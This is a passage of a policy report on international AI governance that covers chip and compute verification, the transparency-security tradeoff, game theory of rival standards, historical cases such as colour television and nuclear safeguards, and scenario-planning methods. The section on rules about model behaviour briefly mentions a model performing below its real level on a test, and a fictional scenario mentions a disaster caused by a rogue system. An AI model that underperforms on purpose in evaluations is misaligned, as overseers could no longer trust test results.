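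Two pieces of research from 2026 improve the prospects for checking declared chips. Gargiulo and Kulp measured what a power sensor can detect when someone tries to fool it, and Cankaya and colleagues worked out a specific design for monitoring networks. But Koopmanschap and Barten, also in 2026, conclude that hidden capacity is the part of the problem most likely to become unmanageable as the limit falls. This is hard to reconcile with the Oxford report's first assumption. If many small data centres can train a large model together, B also has to find the small ones, which satellites miss. The Oxford timetable therefore depends heavily on tracing chips from the factory, and on doing so before many more go untracked.

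### Transparency against secrecy

The more a state reveals about its AI development, the easier it is for a rival to trust their agreement, but the more the rival can learn about the state's technology and defences. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political difficulty for some agreements.

Besides the theft of its models, state A has to fear that an inspector could note a site's weak points, or that a monitoring device could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. State B also has secrets to protect, because if it reveals exactly how it tests a model for dangerous abilities, A can prepare the model to pass.

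A neutral data centre would let B test A's model while both sides keep their secrets. A's model and B's tests would go in, and only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would come out. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, B supplies and guards the computers so it can trust the result, while A controls everything that leaves the building. The facility would be an especially attractive target for spies.

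States could reduce the conflict in simpler ways. They could keep AI data centres away from military bases, so that a visit to one doesn't expose the other. They could also delay inspecting a training run until the information is less valuable, though B might then discover a forbidden model only after A had put it to use.

Records of who uses large amounts of compute can expose companies' plans and customers' activities, and Ansari warns that an authoritarian government could abuse these records. Checking only very large clusters would spare most users, but setting the size threshold too high would leave more room for hidden training.

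### Rules that are harder to check

A compute limit is easier to check than other rules because large data centres are expensive and hard to move, while the other rules concern things that a state can change or copy with much less effort.

A rule about **model behaviour** might forbid models from helping to attack a power grid. B would need a reliable test for that ability, and would have to make sure that A had submitted the same model it was using and that the model wasn't performing below its real level. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests too immature to establish many important properties. The result may also soon be out of date, because A could pass the test honestly and then change the model within a week. Ansari reports that adapting a trained model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it.

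**Algorithms** leave even less physical evidence. A new training method may fit in a short file or in a researcher's memory, and B could never prove that A had not discovered it. Better algorithms also weaken the compute limit. If they made training ten times more efficient, a run of 10^25 operations could produce a model that previously needed 10^26. The states would have to lower the limit to match, and in the earlier example the number of hidden chips needed to exceed it would fall from 7,900 to 790.

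**Small and mobile systems** are hard to check for a different reason. A may have thousands of drones, each of which may carry its own AI model. Inspectors would need access to the weapon's software, sensors and perhaps its tactics, and A could install new software after they left. It would be especially hard to check that a human approves each attack, since the drone might look the same either way. This is one reason to expect little verification of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, even if the two governments put it in writing.

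### One verification regime or two

Two states could agree on the same compute limit and still end up with separate systems for checking it. The split could start with the hardware. Nvidia and China's Huawei have both built or announced confidential computing for their AI chips. American inspectors might accept a record signed by an Nvidia chip but suspect that Huawei could forge records from its own chips, and Chinese inspectors might suspect the same of Nvidia. Neither side can easily rule out forgery, because no known method can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

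If each bloc trained and certified its own inspectors, the two regimes could diverge further, because the inspectors might use different procedures and reach different conclusions about the same site. Chinese and American officials would also have good reason to reject a system that let the other government switch off chips remotely. Each bloc might then run checks among its own members, where trust was already higher, and rely on intelligence to watch the other.

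Separate systems would also produce evidence in different forms. One might store hashes of network traffic, while the other recorded power readings every second. Even if both re-ran training jobs, they might save different intermediate results or allow different rounding errors. Records from one system could then be impossible to check in the other. The systems would be incompatible in the sense used earlier, whether or not the two governments trusted each other. The longer each side built data centres around its own system, the more it would cost to change.

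Shared, open designs could prevent much of this. Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use identical monitoring devices that are as simple as possible, with published designs that experts from both sides can examine. Each state could then take apart a random sample to check that the factory followed the design. Harack and colleagues want open projects to start this work before any treaty exists, partly because companies that operate in several regions would benefit from compatible rules.

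Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that contains no processor both sides have to trust. Each state relies on the parts it controls and uses an optical splitter to watch what passes between them. American and Chinese inspectors could therefore use the same design without first agreeing on whose chips are safe. If the device works as intended, it would remove the most technical reason for having two separate verification regimes.

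The case for a shared system is strongest for equipment outside the AI chips, because that equipment can be simple enough for both sides to inspect. It is weaker for features inside the chips, because Nvidia and Huawei are unlikely to reveal their full designs to each other's governments. Even with an open design, the two sides would still need a political agreement on who can enter a data centre, where to build the neutral facility and what happens when two teams of inspectors disagree. That agreement would be easier to reach if both sides' engineers were already working with the same devices and file formats.

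## What makes rivals share a standard or keep their own

Two rival governments can end up with separate test methods or monitoring devices even when both would gain from sharing one. Each would prefer the shared version to be its own, and each may see a danger in relying on the other's. A simple game-theoretic model shows when these motives outweigh the gain from sharing.

### A game with two standards

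Suppose two blocs each have a standard for testing AI models, and each must choose which of the two to use. The payoffs are illustrative, and each pair lists bloc 1's payoff first.

| | Bloc 2 uses standard 1 | Bloc 2 uses standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 uses standard 1 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Bloc 1 uses standard 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

If both use standard 1, bloc 1 gets 4 because its companies and laboratories already follow it. Bloc 2 must retrain its testers but no longer repeats every test for export, so it gets 2. With separate standards, each gets 1. In the remaining cell, each bloc uses the other's standard, which neither would want. Both outcomes with a shared standard are equilibria, meaning neither bloc can gain by changing its choice alone.

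When rivals want to share a standard but prefer different ones, game theorists call the situation a "battle of the sexes", after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Mattli and Büthe applied it to international product standards, because divergent national standards are among the most important non-tariff barriers to trade.

If adopting a rival's standard carries a security penalty, s, the bloc that adopts it gets 2 − s, whereas it would get 1 by keeping its own. It therefore adopts the rival's standard only if s is below 1. If s is above 1, each bloc does better with its own standard whatever the other does, so separate standards are the only equilibrium.

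| Security cost s | Adopter's payoff | Total if they share | Total if they split | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2 | They share |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | They split, although sharing would produce more |
| 5 | −3 | 1 | 2 | They split, and sharing would produce less |

When s is 2, a deal could still keep both blocs on a shared standard. If both used standard 1, bloc 1 could give bloc 2 benefits worth 1.5, such as cheap patent licences or a larger say in revisions. The payoffs would then be 2.5 for bloc 1 and 1.5 for bloc 2, both higher than with separate standards. Such deals are possible until s reaches 4.

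The two blocs may also face different security losses from adopting each other's standard. If bloc 1 would lose only 0.5 by adopting standard 2, while bloc 2 would lose 2 by adopting standard 1, both will adopt standard 2. The bloc with more to lose keeps its own standard, so each has a reason to exaggerate its losses. David and Monroe (1994), in *Standards development strategies under incomplete information*, asked whether such hidden preferences help explain why committees take so long to write standards.

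A crosswalk, which translates between two standards, makes a split less harmful but also more likely. If it raises the payoff from separate standards from 1 to 1.5, the blocs will split once s exceeds 0.5.

For AI, the security risk depends on what the blocs share. An agreed definition of "AI system" reveals no secrets. But a rival that wrote the test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks might know which attacks the test misses. The risk is highest for inspections that could expose model weights. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that China can't accept outside access to confidential weights. Rivals can therefore share definitions for years without getting any closer to joint inspections.

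### Bargaining power

The political scientist Stephen Krasner made the classic argument that cooperation also involves a fight over which bargain to choose. He studied radio, satellites and telecommunications, and found that states mostly disagreed about which point to pick on the "Pareto frontier", the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the game, (4,2) and (2,4) both lie on it. A better-informed committee can't settle the choice between them, because both sides already understand it. Krasner attributed the results to the states' interests and relative power.

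His argument applies only when all sides prefer some common arrangement to none and no side can get what it wants alone. Radio spectrum fits well, because two countries that broadcast on the same frequency near a border interfere with each other's signals. AI testing fits less well, because the United States can test models by its own methods without disturbing China's tests, so both can manage without an agreement. A compute limit is closer to the radio case, since neither state gains much from restraining itself alone.

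Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, worked out what happens when large powers agree or disagree. Internet Governance Project's *Drezner muffs internet governance* (2007) summarises the four results:

| Do the US and the EU agree? | Other countries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No determined opposition | Harmonised standards that work worldwide |
| Yes | Many refuse to go along | "Club" standards, set in a smaller forum |
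| No | Allies cluster around each power | Rival standards |
| No | Views diverge widely | "Sham" standards that nobody can enforce |

In his lead essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Drezner explained that governments coordinate when the gain exceeds the cost of changing their existing rules. This cost is highest in mature industries that can't easily move, such as farming, which is why the United States and Europe kept different rules on genetically modified crops and other countries split between them. Frontier AI testing is young, so changing methods still costs fairly little, but the cost will rise as each bloc trains auditors and builds laboratories around its own methods.

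In 2007, Drezner counted only the United States and the EU as great powers. In a reply to his essay, Ann Florini objected that China and India would soon make rules too. She also doubted that a state has one clear interest, since companies and campaigners fight over what their government should want. Both objections apply to AI. There are now at least three powers to satisfy, and the American position depends partly on whether the federal government or California sets it.

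AI has features of more than one row of the table. American and European frontier-safety evidence overlaps enough to support a club standard. The New Delhi summit declaration is close to a sham standard because it requires no change in how anyone tests models. Rival standards would need two groups of allies, and García-Herrero sees two forming in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026). The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure, in December 2025. In July 2026 China gathered 29 countries in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Neither group is known to have a common AI test, so for now they are only possible foundations for rival standards.

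Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thought the typology worked "about 75-80% of the time" but failed when applied to the internet, according to Cato Unbound's *Best of the Blogs* (2007). The figure is his impression as a reviewer, not a count.

### Whether Europe can set the standard alone

Drezner's theory requires large powers to agree, but Anu Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU can often spread its rules without agreement. Companies change their products to keep access to the European market, then sell the same version elsewhere because making several versions would cost more. Foreign governments may later copy the rules, sometimes because companies that already comply ask them to.

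Bradford listed five conditions for this in a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*. AI meets some of them better than others:

| Condition | Does AI in the EU meet it? |
|---|---|
| A consumer market too large to give up | Mostly, though companies sometimes delay or withhold products |
| Capacity to regulate | Partly: the AI Office has strong powers but may lack staff |
| Political will for strict rules | Less than in 2024, since the EU has delayed its high-risk rules |
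| Targets that can't move away | Yes for sales to Europeans, no for training and research |
| Production that companies can't cheaply divide by market | It depends on the rule |

Wilkinson and colleagues report the criticism that Europe has few frontier companies and makes few chips. Bradford's theory depends on European buyers, so this matters less for the theory than for political will. A government that worries about falling behind may soften its rules.

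The last condition is the most useful for understanding AI. A developer that trains one very expensive model can't easily give Europeans a version with less knowledge of biological weapons. If the AI Office requires better tests for such knowledge, the developer will probably run them on the model it sells everywhere. But software can change labels and answers to political questions according to the user's country. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for frontier testing than for content rules.

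Bradford also claims that rival standards don't arise where all five conditions hold, because the stricter regulator's rules prevail. That works when rules can be ranked by strictness, as deadlines for reporting incidents can. But Chinese and American requirements for how AI models answer political questions conflict, so neither set is the stricter one.

What developers write shows little sign of the effect so far. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, and found that explicit references to the EU's AI Act were rare. Developers who mentioned it mostly claimed to comply, passed responsibility to users, or said the Act didn't apply to them. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that only the French company Mistral cited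 the Act, in a supplementary document, although providers generally used the vocabulary of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) argues the opposite, that the Act is having an effect abroad similar to the GDPR's. It cites Bradford's 2019 book in support, but that book came out before the Commission proposed the Act. It also reports critics who doubt that European rules suit countries with different economies and less capacity to enforce them. South Korea's law is better evidence that governments borrow from Europe, although its compute threshold is the same as California's.

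Counting mentions is weak evidence because a company can change its testing without citing the law that prompted it. The privacy study also predates the Commission's enforcement powers. Better evidence would come from comparing the tests a company ran before and after the EU required them, and checking whether it also ran them on models it never sold in Europe.

### Six past cases

Colour television is the classic case of rivals failing to agree on a standard. The United States approved its NTSC system in 1953. France then developed SECAM and West Germany developed PAL. International meetings in Vienna in 1965 and Oslo in 1966 failed to produce a single European system, and France had already won Soviet support for SECAM. In 1967, West Germany began colour broadcasts in PAL, while France and the Soviet Union began theirs in the incompatible SECAM.

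The three colour television systems lasted until digital television replaced them. *Standard Setting in High-Definition Television* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1992) described NTSC as almost 40 years old and well known for its flicker and low resolution. A country can also want a separate standard for reasons other than security. *Do incompatible network standards lead to domestic benefits?* (Pargal, 1996) uses colour television to examine whether governments can help their own companies by choosing an incompatible standard.

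In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use WAPI, its own security standard for wireless networks. Foreign manufacturers would have needed to work with selected Chinese companies to get the encryption method. The US government objected, and in April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. ISO and IEC members rejected WAPI as an international standard in 2006 and chose the security method used in Wi-Fi. China later allowed phones that supported both methods, so WAPI remained as an extra feature.

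**Mobile telephony** standards diverged and later converged. The ITU accepted China's TD-SCDMA as one of several 3G standards in 2000. In January 2009 the Chinese government assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and gave two foreign-developed standards to the smaller operators. Hardly anyone used TD-SCDMA outside China. Chinese, European and American companies then worked on 5G in the same standards body, 3GPP, which completed the first specifications in 2017 and 2018.

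A common 5G standard did not make governments accept each other's suppliers, even when the equipment met the standard. Australia barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018, and Britain decided in 2020 to remove the company's equipment from its networks by the end of 2027.

**Nuclear safeguards** are the inspections and accounts that show whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates from 1957, and Euratom, the European nuclear community, set up its own inspectorate soon afterwards. The two signed an agreement in 1973 that took effect in 1977. The IAEA uses Euratom's findings but can check them independently. Argentina and Brazil, former nuclear rivals, created a joint agency in 1991 whose Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine sites and vice versa. This agency also works with the IAEA under an agreement that took effect in 1994.

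UN talks on **rules for states in cyberspace** split in 2018. A group of government experts had agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015, including one against attacking critical infrastructure, but its successor deadlocked in 2017. According to The Indian Express, the General Assembly then created a Russian-sponsored group open to all members and an American-backed group of experts. In 2021 both groups reaffirmed the same 11 norms. A permanent body has since succeeded the open group, but its rules are still not binding.

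| Case | Subject | Outcome | Did separate standards last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour television, 1953–67 | Product | Three systems | Yes |
| WAPI and Wi-Fi, 2003–06 | Product, with a security dispute | Wi-Fi prevailed | No |
| China's 3G, 2000–09 | Product | A separate standard for China's largest operator | Yes, for that generation |
| 5G, 2017–20 | Product, with a security dispute | One standard, but some governments exclude Chinese suppliers | No |
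| Nuclear safeguards, 1957–94 | Security | Regional and global inspectors with linked systems | No |
| UN cyber groups, 2018–21 | Security | Two groups, the same voluntary norms | No |

### How the choice of cases changes the base rate

In two of the six cases, or 33%, separate standards lasted. An analyst could get quite different figures from the same history:

| What the analyst counts | Splits | Base rate |
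|---|---|---|
| All six cases | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Products only | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Security only | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 3G and 5G as one case, judged by how it ended | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| All six, with 5G as a split because governments refused suppliers | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| All six and five more from Drezner's essay | 4 of 11 | 36% |

Two of Drezner's five cases count as splits: genetically modified crops, and online speech and privacy. The other three, financial rules, the technical management of the internet and drug patents, count as agreements between the United States and the EU, even though poorer countries resisted some of them.

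Whether a case counts as shared or divided also depends on the year it is judged. Mobile telephony looked divided in 2009, and UN cyber rules looked divided in 2018. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's sites, would have looked like a lasting success for decades, but it ended in 2019.

Famous cases probably overstate how often rivals split, because people write histories of fights like the one over colour television and pay less attention to standards that everyone adopted without a quarrel. But the 0% for security is too reassuring, because it rests on two cases and counts modest results as success. The UN groups agreed on non-binding norms. In the nuclear case, Euratom's members and the IAEA weren't enemies, yet they needed almost 20 years to link their systems.

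Product standards are the better comparison for AI management standards, since companies want to sell in several markets and rivals give away little by sharing a text. Interstate verification is closer to nuclear safeguards. Frontier testing partly resembles both, and 5G may be the best comparison for it. Engineers could agree on how to run a test while governments still distrusted whoever ran it. The right cases for a base rate therefore depend on which of these layers the forecast concerns.

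### Hardware that splits and software that spreads

García-Herrero expects AI to split only partly, with hardware dividing between blocs while models and techniques continue to cross. She argues that governments can restrict hardware because it comes from few suppliers and officials can count chips and stop them at a border. Software is much harder to contain. Once a Chinese developer has released a model's weights, Washington can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Developers can also train a cheap model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation that leaves very little trace.

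The hardware barrier between the United States and China is incomplete, because some chips are untraced and Chinese companies rent others abroad. If China's own chip industry grows, the two hardware systems will become more separate, but the United States will lose some of its control over the Chinese one. Software also depends partly on hardware, since programs written for Nvidia's chips often need substantial changes to run well on Huawei's.

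Using the argument to predict whether standards will split raises a larger problem, because a model can spread everywhere without foreign regulators accepting the safety evidence from its home country. A Brazilian company can download a Chinese model in an afternoon, but that doesn't oblige Brazil's regulator to accept the Chinese assessment. Spread can even increase security concerns. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025, soon after they became popular abroad.

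Open models help in one respect, because American and Chinese laboratories can test identical weights without revealing secrets and then compare results. Any difference would have to come from the testing method. With closed models, neither side could be sure it had tested the same system as the other. García-Herrero's argument therefore gives good reason to expect shared technology and some reason to think shared testing is possible, but it doesn't show that governments will accept each other's certificates.

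### Whether a crisis would bring common rules

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI rules may be possible only after a crisis. In their view, the United States and China both put national advantage first, so better summits won't change much. A serious failure could give governments more to lose by doing nothing and weaken the people who normally block agreements.

Three crises since 2007 led to different amounts of international rule-making. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and expertise to respond. It led to the Financial Stability Board and to Basel III, a set of international capital rules for banks. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised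 its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed, because no international body had the authority or a plan. COVID-19 has an official death toll of more than seven million, but it produced few lasting international institutions or rules.

They derive four conditions for success from these cases: the harm falls on all the major powers, its cause is clear, institutions already exist, and someone has the recognised authority to act. Only the financial crisis met all four internationally. On their evidence, even a very large crisis doesn't reliably lead to common rules.

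A crisis may not be necessary either. The GCSP opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) points to agreement that developed without one. Governments with very different politics worry about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. Several use a compute threshold near 10^26 operations. In June President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before release.

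The article shows that governments have similar concerns, but it relies heavily on voluntary schemes, guidance and draft laws. None of these requires one state to accept another's test results. Its examples are evidence against the claim that nothing can happen before a crisis, but weaker evidence against the claim that rivals will adopt binding rules only after a shock.

A crisis could also make the split harder to end. In the game, if a crisis adds b to what each bloc gains from common rules, a bloc that adopts its rival's standard gets 2 + b − s, and will do so if b is greater than s − 1. With s at 1.5, the blocs start with separate standards.

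- AI trading systems fail in both blocs on the same day. Common rules become more valuable, so b is 1, and s stays at 1.5. The adopter gets 1.5, which is better than 1, and the blocs share a standard.
- An AI system shuts down a power grid in one bloc, whose government blames the other. Common rules are again worth 1 more, but fear of the rival raises s to 3. The adopter would get 0, and the blocs stay apart.

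The second kind of crisis seems at least as likely as the first. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that crises with disputed origins, or with someone obvious to blame, are the least likely to produce good rules. AI would make both problems worse. An attacker in one country could use a model from a second, modified by a programmer in a third, and investigators might never agree on who was responsible.

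Existing institutions would also shape the response. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give their AI safety institutes a formal role in crises. This makes sense because the institutes already test models together, but China isn't in their network. In an emergency, the network's members would probably turn to each other first and agree on tests within days, while China worked through its own laboratories and partners. Both sets of emergency rules could then become permanent simply because each had worked well enough for the countries using it.

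## Building scenarios of the next five years

The same crisis could bring rivals together or push them further apart, so someone who must choose a policy before the outcome is clear can work out a few coherent scenarios and check how the policy would fare in each.

The oil company Shell made scenario building famous in the early 1970s. Its planners described one set of scenarios in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and another in which growth continued. According to Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi's *Polyscene* (2026), Shell's managers had therefore already thought through a disruption when the 1973 oil embargo began.

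Planners require a scenario to be possible, internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and it should also challenge what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set must also differ in structure, since four versions of one story would test a plan only once. A scenario doesn't have to be likely, and Abdelwahed and colleagues treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible.

### From a decision to early signs

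A hypothetical country trades with Europe, the United States and China, and plans to build an AI testing laboratory. By mid-2027 its government must choose between two designs. The cheaper one uses European methods and produces a short report for European authorities. The more expensive one also keeps the full record of every test, so that American or Chinese specialists could rescore the results by their own methods.

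The team should first write down the decision the scenarios are meant to inform, because without it almost any fact about AI can look relevant. Britain's health department worked this way when it adapted the national scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It assumed there would be advanced AI, since its question was how the health system would use it. It also narrowed "global cooperation" to whether Britain would build or buy its AI, and how much influence the country would have over international standards.

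The laboratory's five-year horizon runs to the end of 2031, by which time the EU's high-risk rules should have applied for three or four years. Built-in monitoring features won't be common in AI chips by then, so no scenario should depend on them.

Next, the team lists drivers, the things that could change the answer. For the laboratory, these might include US-China relations, the price of Chinese models, the missing European standards and a serious AI accident. Important drivers whose direction seems fairly clear, such as more capable models, are trends and belong in every scenario. The scenarios should differ on the critical uncertainties, which are important drivers that could go either way. The team should also ask what would happen if each trend stopped, because trends can surprise people. For example, the start date of the high-risk rules looked fixed until the EU moved it.

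Suppose the team picks two critical uncertainties as its axes: relations between the United States and China, and where the country's hospitals, banks and ministries get their AI models.

| | Models mostly from one bloc | Models from several blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Managed relations | One bloc's reports are enough, and few authorities ask for more | Authorities compare methods and can reuse each other's test records |
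| Hostile relations | The country works inside one bloc, and the others refuse its reports | Each bloc wants its own tests, and full records save some of the repeated work |

Each cell then needs a narrative that explains who does what, in what order and why. In the hostile future with several suppliers, the trade truce might lapse in January 2027, ending the AI dialogue as well. In 2028 the country's hospitals adopt a cheap Chinese model, while its banks stay with an American one. A year later, American buyers start refusing reports from any laboratory that also works for Chinese developers, so a laboratory serving both has to set up two separate teams. Writing this out exposes gaps that are hard to see in the table. If nobody can explain why American buyers would care about a laboratory's other customers, the story needs a better cause or a different event.

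Good early signs are events that would happen in some scenarios but not others. More capable models would appear in all four scenarios, so their arrival would not help the government work out which one it was in. A contract that excludes laboratories with Chinese customers would suggest hostile relations. For each sign, the team should record where to look for it and what the government would do if it appeared.

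In this example, the full records are useful mainly when the country uses models from several blocs, whether or not the United States and China get along. The government has some control over where its ministries buy AI, so it should review its own purchasing plans before commissioning another study of US-China relations.

### Two axes

The table above uses the two-by-two method, which is quick, easy to remember and good at making a group consider futures it would rather ignore. Its usefulness depends on who chooses the axes and whether they can vary independently. For example, hostile relations might force the invented country to buy from one bloc, making one of the four cells nearly impossible.

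The Brussels think tank CEPS used two such grids in a workshop on Europe's AI in 2045. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21 experts, including six from CEPS, worked on the grids for two days. CEPS staff had chosen the axes beforehand. One grid combined global governance (fragmented or coordinated) with who leads research (markets or governments). The other combined the speed of AI progress with whether AI replaces or assists workers.

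The participants wrote "headlines from 2045" and marked each other's scenarios with blue dots for sound reasoning and red dots for errors. They thought fragmentation made standards harder to enforce across borders but gave countries more autonomy and room to innovate. They saw more potential in coordinated governance, provided it pursued the right goals.

The two grids allow 16 combinations, and CEPS developed two of them. In one, governance is coordinated, markets lead research, progress is fast and AI replaces workers. In the other, governance is fragmented, governments lead research, progress is slower and AI assists workers. All four drivers change at once, so a reader can't tell whether fragmented governance or government-led research explains the slower progress. A third scenario that changed only the governance would help to separate the two effects.

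### More than two uncertainties

Morphological analysis lets a team use more drivers. The team lists the possible states of each driver, forms every combination and removes those that make no sense. Britain's Government Office for Science first did this for AI in 2023, with more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 2^5 = 32 combinations. The team checked the outcomes against one another and kept 13 combinations. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, officials made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty and rewrote all the narratives.

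For *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, another Brussels think tank, cut 25 parameters to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. The result was five scenarios with two endings each. Twenty experts commented on the drafts.

The method starts with many combinations, but a few judgements can decide which ones remain. Ruling out a single pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations, or a quarter. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI could make AI research at least three times faster, because it thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as such an urgent matter of national security. The British officials' "Open Frontier" scenario is close to what the Centre excluded, since AI progress slows but the world still largely divides into American and Chinese spheres of influence. The two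 sets of scenarios don't strictly contradict each other, because the Centre defines its arms race by huge state projects. But someone who read only the Centre's scenarios might conclude that slow progress prevents a split.

The Centre also left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, because it wanted a manageable number of scenarios and thought misuse mattered more for policy. It did not consider these futures unlikely, so their absence is no evidence that open models lead to disaster. The staff also chose the growth rates in the training compute graphs to suit the stories, from 2.5 times a year in the slowest scenario to 3.5 in the fastest, so the graphs are not evidence for them.

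### Asking experts in rounds

In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views before they answer again. People who could never meet can take part, and anonymity stops one senior person from dominating. The classic version is meant to produce consensus, but answers can simply drift towards the middle. A Policy Delphi is meant to map the disagreements instead.

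In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) report a Policy Delphi on European AI governance from mid-2024. They invited 203 experts and got answers from 29, mostly academics, think-tank staff and EU policymakers. Only 12 took part in both rounds, and industry supplied two answers in the first round and one in the second.

In the first round, respondents judged whether strong global AI governance by 2030, through treaties or international bodies, was desirable and likely. While 86% called it desirable, only 28%, or about six people, thought it likely. 37% thought it unlikely, and 36% chose the neutral option, which could mean that they saw even odds or had no idea. They answered two years before the US-China dialogue began, so a new panel might be more hopeful about talks, or more doubtful after the latest chip controls.

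In the second round, standards bodies such as ISO and IEC scored highest as forums for global cooperation, with 69 points out of 95. International agreements were almost level at 68, and the UN scored considerably lower. Yet 80% of the panel rejected the idea that Europe should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessment and codes of practice. The two answers are compatible if the experts want common standards that public authorities enforce.

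### Working backwards and playing roles

Backcasting starts with a future and works back through the steps needed to reach it. Suppose the invented government wants authorities in two blocs to accept its laboratory's reports by 2031. It might need a trial agreement by 2030, a comparison of results on the same model by 2029 and a shared record format by 2028. The laboratory would then have to start keeping full records in 2027.

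Backcasting helps people think beyond what is easiest today, but a plan can look sensible even when one step depends on a foreign regulator that has no reason to take it. The Government Office for Science therefore tells teams to separate what they control from what they can only influence. In this case, the government controls little beyond the records.

A team normally works back from the future it wants, but the CEPS participants started from two futures that staff had selected and looked for policies that would make the best of each. They found it hard to stay within constraints such as protectionist trade blocs. The effort is worthwhile for a subject like fragmentation, because most governments could not prevent a split on their own and would have to live with it.

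Tabletop exercises test how people might react. Participants play governments, companies or regulators and must respond to news from a facilitator. For example, they learn that an AI agent has shut down a port and that two laboratories disagree about which model it used. The American team has an hour to decide whether to use the incident channel with China and what to send. It may discover that nobody knows who can release the developer's test records.

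A single session of a role-playing exercise produces one story, which depends heavily on the players and the script. Europeans who play Chinese officials may act out a European idea of China. Organisers can repeat the exercise with different players, but the share of sessions that end badly still doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome in reality.

Many workshops assign no roles. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held one in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day on five scenarios for 2030. The scenarios differed in how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, *AI National Security Scenarios*). A background paper had already introduced the scenarios, so the participants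 mostly tested ideas that the organisers had chosen.

### Letting software do the work

Scenarios about AI go out of date quickly. The British government published its first set in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later. The Centre for Future Generations imagined the American and Chinese presidents setting up an AI hotline after a disaster with a rogue system. In reality, the two governments agreed to create an incident channel in September 2026. Software could make scenarios cheaper to redo.

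In *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) replaced a whole Delphi panel with one language model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which simulated the organiser and every expert. Each simulated expert had a randomly chosen nationality, education, career and specialism. The researchers repeated the five-round process three times. The results included geopolitical tension, economic inequality and regulation among the main influences on the future of generative AI.

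Agreement within a panel simulated by one model is very weak evidence, because all its members learned from the same data. If the model has picked up the idea that US-China rivalry will divide AI, a simulated Brazilian engineer and a simulated French lawyer will probably both repeat it. Running the survey three times can show that the model's answers are stable, but they could still be wrong. The organiser also based new questions on the average answers and ignored how widely they varied, so it could easily miss the disagreements that a Policy Delphi is meant to find.

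Polyscene, a program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, uses logic to search for scenarios. An analyst lists the actors, their aims and the events that can follow from one another. The program then searches for every outcome reachable within a set number of events and produces a chain of events leading to each.

One test used six countries, which form 15 pairs and therefore allow 2^15 = 32,768 combinations of wars. It started from data for January 2021 and allowed five events. The program found eight narratives, in which five of the pairs went to war. Three of these five wars had broken out by January 2026. The researchers presumably wrote the rules after the wars had started, which makes this result less impressive. The program also gave no probabilities to distinguish the three real wars from the other two. In a second test, on shipping, it found the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal but missed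 the factory stoppages of January 2024.

Polyscene can cover far more combinations than a workshop can. But analysts who applied it to AI standards would still have to write a rule for how hostile governments treat inspections, and the output would depend on that rule.

### What the exercises make of divided governance

In a story for 2030 from Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, global coordination on AI safety standards has collapsed, and regulation is fragmented and largely symbolic. The story follows rAIdar, an invented Dutch company that sells radar software to the defence ministry and attracts a takeover bid from Google's parent company. Governments and their technology companies move closer together because both fear falling behind. These closer ties would plausibly damage trust in test evidence, since a foreign regulator has good reason to doubt a government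 that checks its own military supplier.

The exercises bring in divided governance at different points:

| Exercise | How divided governance enters | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | As one of six uncertainties, scored from 1 (fragmentation and conflict) to 5 (shared standards) | Two scenarios score 1; the others score 2, 3 and 5 |
| Centre for Future Generations | A binding safety agreement is one of nine parameters | One ending has a global treaty, another has competing blocs |
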